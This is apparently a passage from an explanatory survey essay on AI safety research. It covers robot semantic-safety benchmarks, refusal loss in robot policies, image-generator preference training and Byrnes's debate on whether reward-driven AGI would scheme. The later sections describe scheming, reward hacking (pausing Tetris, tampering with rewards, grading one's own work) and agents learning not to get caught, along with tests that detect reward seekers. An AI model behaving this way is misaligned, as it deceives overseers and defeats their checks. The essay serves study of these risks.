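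*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test that compares a model's judgments with people's on whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. To avoid the danger of staging hazardous scenes, the team had an image generator edit ordinary pictures from robots and people at work, for example by adding a small child next to the robot. Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports and from science fiction.

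AI models wrote most of the rules too. Given an edited picture, a model proposed a rule to prevent the danger. To improve a rule, it generated a case in which the rule would give the wrong result, then wrote an amendment to cover that case. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

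The team also ran the test with the model told to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution, to find out how much the rules themselves contributed. These are some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
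| 32 generated and amended rules | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated and amended rules | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Even without a constitution, the model agreed with people most of the time, so it already represented much of what was at stake. The best constitution raised agreement by only about four points in normal use. The team's headline figure of 84.3% averages that constitution's two scores.

Rules mattered far more when the model's own judgement was unreliable. A model needs little moral sense to apply a rule against leaving a fenced area, for example. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model without rules, which had to answer a vaguer question. The best constitution was also the highest scorer of 339 on the same test, so its score may be inflated, and at about 300,000 characters it is too long for quick decisions. Rules can also misfire. In a live demonstration, the model objected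 to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule about protecting fragile items.

ASIMOV measures judgement about instructions, but a robot that judges instructions well can still have a movement policy with no judgement. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the movement policies themselves, using pairs of scenes that call for the same movement but where only one is safe. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it pushes an object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. If a robot can do the safe version but stops before completing the dangerous one, clumsiness is probably not the reason.

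The team trained four vision-language-action models on the safe versions only. As the models got better at these, they also completed the dangerous versions more often, and the same problem appeared on a real robot arm. Robot developers want skills to generalise to new objects, but in these models the skills generalised without the judgement to use them safely.

Next, Chen and colleagues mixed in demonstrations of refusal, in which the robot moves towards the objects and then returns to its resting position. The models tended to learn surface patterns, which failed when a safe scene and a dangerous one looked or sounded alike. As with the cheese preferences, the demonstrations show what to avoid but not why. An outside vision-language model that could block actions also missed some kinds of danger.

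Fixing problems with more practice is harder for robots than for chatbots. Practice with real robots is expensive, and a robot that explores unsafe behaviour during training can do physical damage, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out. A chatbot can write a harmful answer during training and receive a low score without anyone getting hurt.

### Whether refusals survive training on movements

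Chatbots usually refuse plainly harmful requests, but training the same kind of model on robot movements can remove its means of refusing. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested robot models that produce only movements, so they cannot refuse in words. One of them, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed simple kitchen tasks about as often when the instruction gave a harmful purpose as when it gave a harmless one. π0.5 can plan in words, which might allow it to refuse, but the tested version produced movements without that step.

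Robot training may also weaken a model's internal representation of harm, since learning movements can degrade its other knowledge. Karne and Balaji tested for this by training simple classifiers to detect harmful instructions from a model's internal features. The classifiers were almost perfect on the original language models and less accurate on those models after robot training.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A classifier given only which words appeared did nearly as well as the classifiers on the original models, so those classifiers may have detected vocabulary more than harm. The information could also survive in a form that a simple classifier misses. Both robot models had been specialised for one simulated kitchen, so broader robot training might do less damage.

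LAP and *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both try to preserve a model's knowledge by describing movements in words. This could protect knowledge about harm as well as knowledge about objects, but a robot that still recognises objects has not necessarily kept its knowledge about harm. For example, it may recognise a corkscrew but no longer distinguish good reasons for using it from bad ones.

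Stopping is also more complicated for a robot than for a chatbot. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes policies that had learned not to carry out a prohibited task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Several of them did not attempt the task when they controlled the robot from the beginning, but completed it if they took over when the robot was already holding the bottle. They had learned not to start the task, but not that it was forbidden. A chatbot can end its answer at any word, but a robot that lets go of the bottle will break it, so the robot has to learn a safe alternative for whatever position it is in.

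These results favour having a model that still works in words decide what to do, as when GPT-6 Astra hands movement to a specialised policy. This protects people only if the language model detects the danger in time, which is difficult for a model that takes seconds to respond.

### Taste and harm in image generators

Developers post-train image generators on human preferences, mostly about how pictures look. A reward model trained on comparisons from many people learns something like their average taste, and post-training then exaggerates that taste.

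Suppose 60% of people prefer a glossy picture to a plain one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards gloss or 60% love it and 40% hate it. With β at 0.25, the ideal post-trained model multiplies the odds of the glossy picture by exp(0.41/0.25), or about 5. If the base model produced both kinds equally often, the post-trained model produces glossy pictures about 84% of the time. With β at 0.1, the figure is about 98%. A modest majority preference can therefore make nearly all the pictures glossy even without reward hacking, which image generators are also prone to.

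Averaging people's preferences is a nuisance in matters of taste, but it is the wrong standard for harm. A realistic picture of a politician accepting a bribe that never happened may be sharp, well lit and faithful to the prompt, and people comparing it with a blurry version would choose it. It is harmful because it is false and someone may publish it as true, and neither fact is visible in the picture. A rule against sexual images of real people without their consent also applies however good the images are and however much the people who request them like the results. It excludes those images outright instead of trading one quality against another, as preferences do.

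Developers could ask raters to judge images for harm instead of beauty and train a second reward model on the answers. This should work for visible harms, such as gore, but would work badly for harms that depend on consent, truth or the intended use.

Users can at least state values to an image generator, because it takes written prompts. But it can reply only with a picture. Its developers could train it to return a blank picture for forbidden requests, or have a language model read the prompt first. A model that already rewrites prompts, like the one in front of Veo 3, could also decline them. The whole system can then follow a rule about consent, even though the image generator itself has learned nothing about it.

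### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of biological models

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all the main branches of life. Its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model predicted those viruses' sequences poorly.

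A chatbot's developers have more precise control, because they can keep virology textbooks in the training data and train the model to help a student while declining a dangerous request. Evo 2 takes in and returns only DNA letters, so users can't explain what they want, and its developers can't tell it what to decline. The developers therefore restricted what the model could represent.

The restriction withholds the model's help from people who design vaccines or study how a virus might change, as well as from anyone who means harm. Later work on a model can also weaken such exclusions.

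Biological models can learn from laboratory measurements, as StableESM did with stability, and developers could in principle use measurements of toxicity the same way. But toxicity is only a rough proxy for harm, since some useful medicines are poisonous at higher doses.

Developers could also put a language model between the user and the biological model to ask what each request is for and decide which ones to pass on. People who use the model through a company's website could then explain their purpose, which the biological model alone doesn't allow. This would not constrain anyone who runs Evo 2 on their own computer, which is possible because its developers published the weights. The gap in Evo 2's training data affects every copy, including those.

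## Whether evidence from language models applies to agents driven by reward

Most of the evidence that developers can train values into AI comes from language models, which first learn by copying human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without copying human games. If the most capable future systems are more like AlphaGo Zero than like chatbots, the good conduct of today's chatbots may be poor evidence about how those systems will behave.

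In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that it is. Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could do what human societies do, such as inventing science and technology from scratch. He expects AGI to come from a new kind of system that learns the way the brain does, not from language models. His argument has four steps.

1. Pretraining turns what people write directly into what the model does.
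2. Most of a language model's competence, and its decent conduct, comes from this copying.
3. A brain-like agent would learn by planning towards reward, and would not copy people by default.
4. The good conduct of language models is therefore poor evidence about a brain-like agent.

Byrnes goes further and expects a brain-like AGI to be a schemer unless someone invents new safety techniques, meaning it would act kindly while waiting for a chance to do otherwise. A reader can accept all four steps and still doubt this, because a lack of good evidence about a system is not evidence that it will be ruthless.

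### From observation to behaviour

Pretraining turns the observation that the next letter is "a" into a tendency to write "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because he thinks nothing like it happens in people. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict what skateboarders do, but to skateboard, they have to want to and then send commands to their own muscles. Two people who watch the same skateboarder may therefore behave differently, with one taking up the sport out of admiration and the other avoiding it out of contempt.

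The first step also applies to robot policies trained on teleoperated recordings, which include the motor commands, but not to learning from ordinary video.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic writer on AI risk, objects that language models are predictors, not imitators. He often compares a model to an actress behind a mask, who can play a kind character without being kind. Byrnes replies that this comparison assumes a gap between predicting something and doing it. People have that gap, but a base model outputs what it predicts will come next. This reply is convincing about how a base model selects words, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the network to produce the prediction, which is what the actress is meant to illustrate.

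Another objection is that pretraining only gives a model a range of possible behaviours, and reinforcement learning selects among them. For example, the same base model can continue a conversation as a patient doctor or as a swindler. The brain also learns a great deal by prediction, and reward determines how it uses what it has learned. On this view, language models and brain-like agents differ only in degree.

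Byrnes accepts much of this, and describes post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others. The disagreement is about how much the available patterns matter. Reward selects a chatbot's behaviour from things that people might plausibly write. He thinks that for a brain-like agent, reward would have to build the behaviour from nothing, with no human behaviour to select from.

### How much comes from copying

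Byrnes estimates that copying explains 99% of a current language model's skilled behaviour, and post-training the other 1%. To support this, he gives a "somewhat-made-up" example of a model asked for a difficult proof. One way to measure each stage's contribution is in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

bits = log₂(chance after the stage / chance before it)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Contribution |
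|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 bits |

On these numbers, pretraining contributes about 95% of the total, but that percentage depends heavily on the first row. Random weights would be even less likely to produce a longer proof, so pretraining's share would rise even if post-training worked exactly as before.

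The last two stages also matter more than their share suggests. Together they make the correct proof 300 times as likely, enough to turn a model that nearly always fails into one worth using. An increase of the same size could raise a harmful habit from 0.1% of a model's behaviour to 30%. So even if nearly all of a model's competence comes from pretraining, a small amount of selection could still change its behaviour a lot.

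Experiments on reasoning support the claim about competence. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of reinforcement learning by changing about 4% of a base model's choices, which suggests the model already had most of the skill. Their experiment did not measure honesty or kindness.

Byrnes divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: decent behaviour that stays decent, decent behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as rudeness or incoherence. He thinks the first kind is far more common than the second in a base model, because people who behave well in internet text rarely turn out to be plotting something.

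Training on human feedback removes most of the rudeness and incoherence. But raters can't distinguish reliably decent behaviour from treacherous behaviour that looks decent, so the training doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of a base model's behaviour is reliably decent, 5% is treacherous and 50% is neither. If feedback removes all of the last group, 90% of the remaining behaviour is reliably decent and 10% is treacherous. The ratio is still nine to one, so on this account a chatbot's decent behaviour is mostly genuine, and the reason is pretraining.

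This is plausible, but no one has measured the proportions. Pretraining also produces bad behaviour, such as the death threats Byrnes mentions from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Post-training does more than remove rudeness. For example, Li and colleagues' models often acted harmfully as email agents until further training taught them the reasons behind their rules.

### Planning towards reward

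The brain-like agent Byrnes has in mind would use actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. Such an agent has a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and an actor, which proposes what to do. It also has a critic, which estimates how much reward a situation will eventually lead to, as RECAP's value function does for a robot. The agent predicts the results of possible plans and carries out one that the critic rates highly. Byrnes thinks that, in terms of safety, it would have more in common with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, than with a chatbot.

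The critic learns from its errors, which are calculated with the same sum that RECAP uses to score actions. Suppose the critic estimated 5 points, and the agent then received 1 point and reached a situation with an estimated 7 more to come. The error is 1 + 7 − 5 = +3, so training raises the estimate for the earlier situation. After many such steps, the critic's estimates match the true reward in familiar situations but may be badly wrong in new ones.

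Byrnes uses the example of an agent that sees a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. The agent's world model learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but the critic will rate queueing highly only if ice cream has already been rewarding. The observation itself doesn't make the agent want to do as Ahmed does. Learning what Ahmed feels doesn't make the agent care about him either, just as understanding an animal very well doesn't stop a hunter from killing it.

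An obvious objection is that human brains learn from reward, yet most people care about others and do not want to destroy the world. Byrnes answers that people find company, approval and fitting in rewarding from birth. He thinks the human genome builds in these social drives with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, human kindness shows that a reward-driven system can be kind, but not how developers could build one.

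Developers would therefore have to write the reward themselves, and a program can earn reward in ways they did not intend. One program rewarded for playing Tetris learned to pause the game forever so that it could not lose. Chatbot developers use a reward model trained on human judgements, but Byrnes thinks this works only because the KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to a base model that is already competent. A brain-like agent would need strong training to become competent at all, and strong training would teach it to exploit the reward model's errors. Experiments on image generators support at least part of this argument, since training without the penalty produced high scores but much worse pictures.

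A reward model that penalises the bad actions it detects would also give an ambiguous signal, because an agent can earn the same reward by not doing bad things or by not getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn not to get caught.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the more hopeful possibility that training on human content gives any system human-like concepts, whatever else drives it. An agent trained on a wide range of text might understand "honest" much as people do. Its developers could then base a reward on that concept instead of trying to define honesty in code. Ghasemipour and colleagues found something similar on a small scale, when pretraining on images and text made a robot's reward model better at recognising progress.

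However, an agent can understand a concept without caring about it. The agent watching the queue could have an excellent concept of Ahmed's welfare and use it only to predict what Ahmed will do. Developers would still have to train the agent to be good, but human-like concepts would make this easier because the training could build on concepts the agent already has.

### Whether future agents will keep a pretrained core

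The fourth step matters much less if the agents people build begin as language models. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, says that developers could move gradually from language models to reward-driven agents, and that if something like MuZero returns, it will probably have a language model inside it. He agrees that the two kinds of system can differ a lot in how hard they are to align. But he expects techniques such as training on human feedback, inspecting a model's internal workings and restricting what it can do to carry over.

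Robotics is already moving in this direction. RECAP's robots learned by imitation before they practised, and Vedder expects the field to keep that order.

Byrnes answers that if language models do become AGI, he expects developers to get there by relying much more on reward and by letting the models keep learning after release. Both changes would weaken the influence of human text, which made the models behave well. He also answers that even if such models stayed decent, they might invent the more dangerous kind of AI themselves.

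Continuous learning would make safety tests less reliable. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a safety test from last week still applies. An agent that keeps learning changes as it works, and may come to see options that it could not have considered when it passed the test. A weaker AI would also find it harder to supervise such an agent. If the agent has spent six months building up a company, a supervisor that reads only one in a thousand of its decisions will not know enough to judge them.

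Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* partly agrees with both sides. This commenter expects a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of pretraining to wear away the safety that pretraining provides. But this would happen in stages, so researchers could develop safety methods by studying systems with most of the dangerous abilities before anyone built a system with all of them. Only the last stage would be new, though a mistake there would do the most harm.

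### Whether current AI is evidence at all

Byrnes had earlier made a more limited request, that people who think AI will be easy to control say clearly that their arguments apply only to AI trained much like current language models. For example, some optimists argued that training would remove a secret plan to cause harm, because the part of the network holding the plan could do something more useful. Byrnes replied that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so the argument must fail for at least one kind of learning system.

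Optimists also pointed out that researchers can reset an AI's memory and repeat an experiment exactly. Byrnes answered that if an agent learns continuously, the results may be out of date as soon as it learns something new. He argued that someone would therefore have to make a separate case that such an agent was easy to control, though he did not claim this proved it would be hard.

Some alignment researchers go much further and hold that current AI systems give us almost no data about AGI. They reason that today's models may lack the central features of general intelligence, so we can learn nothing from their limits about a system that has those features. The only examples of powerful general intelligence are people, who can plan, deceive and wipe out their rivals. On this view, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to build something comparable.

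Critics reply that an analogy between people and AGI is useful only if the traits being compared have the same cause in both. People can plan and deceive, but they also tend to care about each other. Knowing which of these traits AGI will share requires knowing what produces each one in people and whether the same cause will be present in AGI. Researchers can at least check claims about language models, because language models already exist.

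Many critics accept that an ordinary chatbot not having caused a catastrophe is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but they say a deliberate experiment can be much more informative. For instance, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and test which methods detect or remove it. The result may apply to any neural network that learns in a similar way. "Almost no data" therefore seems too strong, though it is a fair warning against drawing comfort from pleasant conversations with a chatbot.

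### The growing role of reinforcement learning

Byrnes based his 99% estimate on language models whose abilities came almost entirely from pretraining. *Foom & Doom 2* warns that the estimate might stop being true if training with verifiable rewards grew enough, and that concern about scheming should then rise. This training has since become a much bigger part of development. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) credits the long written reasoning that this training produces with probably speeding up AI progress. The argument about future brain-like agents is therefore beginning to apply, in part, to current language models.

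Byrnes suggests considering how much treacherous behaviour increases for each gain in competence. Some of the increase comes from avoidable mistakes, such as giving a model programming tasks that it can pass by cheating. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tests this with four games, each with a different loophole, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade one's own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes although nobody had told them to. Developers can fix such faults once they find them, but Byrnes does not know whether they can eliminate the increase in treacherous behaviour entirely.

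Newer work tries to replace these general arguments with measurements. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

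A simplified calculation shows why variety could matter. Suppose a model has a separate trick for each training task, and that reward seeking works on every task but starts out a thousandth as likely as each trick. Each of 100 training updates uses one task and multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds at it by 1.1. With one task, the trick and reward seeking grow equally, so the trick stays a thousand times as likely. With ten tasks used equally often, each trick grows in 10 updates, but reward seeking grows in all 100. It gains an extra factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and ends up about five times as likely as any one trick.

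*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a more detailed toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in training can make reward seeking dominant even when it starts out very unlikely. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

But doing what the developers intended also works across many tasks. In the simplified calculation, suppose this disposition starts out 100 times as likely as reward seeking and fails to earn a reward only in the 5% of updates where the grader makes a mistake. Reward seeking gains ground only in those updates, so it would never catch up if the grader made no mistakes. After 100 updates, doing what the developers intended is still about 62 times as likely. After 1,000, reward seeking has gained a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and is slightly ahead.

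So variety alone need not produce a reward seeker. The outcome also depends on how accurate the grader is, how long training lasts and what the model was like beforehand. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines the last of these. It describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which behaviours that are already common when reinforcement learning begins get more chances to earn a reward. If real training works this way, good conduct learned from human text could persist for a while because it is already common, which is more hopeful than the idea that reinforcement learning steadily wears it away.

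Experiments on real models have had mixed results. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but the result is still a reason not to assume that o3 is typical.

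Reinforcement learning can also improve conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The model improved on more than 80% of over 50 alignment tests, and OpenAI says this took only a small amount of training. The result is evidence that reward does not always make a language model's conduct worse. It is weak evidence about agents without pretraining, because this model had already learned the concepts of truthfulness and fairness.

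Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One possible safeguard is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a flaw is allowed in that setting. The model can then exploit the flaw without learning to disobey.

### Observations that could settle the dispute

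Good behaviour in an ordinary test can't settle the disagreement, because a schemer would behave well too. Højmark and colleagues use a more useful method, which changes what a model believes about its grader. According to Apollo Research, this method also picked out a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. That model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of reward seeker, although a more capable one might recognise that the documents were invented and hide its preferences.

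Developers could apply this test to several copies of one base model after different amounts of reinforcement learning, using accurate graders for some copies and faulty ones for others. If the copies became more sensitive to the grader with more training, even when the graders were accurate, that would support Byrnes's worry about an unavoidable side effect of the training. If only the copies trained with faulty graders did so, the problem would look more like one that developers can fix. If heavily trained copies from many developers kept their promises even when they believed that breaking them would earn a reward, that would be strong evidence against his account of how reward changes language models.

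None of these results would directly test the claim that an agent without imitation gets no decency from observing people. Testing it would require an agent that learns about people only through its world model and whose reward does not include their welfare. Byrnes would be right about what happens by default if the agent learned to predict people very well and still helped them only when that increased its reward, but wrong if it repeatedly helped them when that reduced its reward and it had no reason to expect anything in return.

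Companies may build such agents before anyone runs this experiment. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and his Oak Lab wants its agents to learn from their own experience "rather than from us", as the piece puts it. Agents that learn this way would be much closer to the one Byrnes describes than any chatbot is, so safety tests on chatbots would be a weak reason to trust them.
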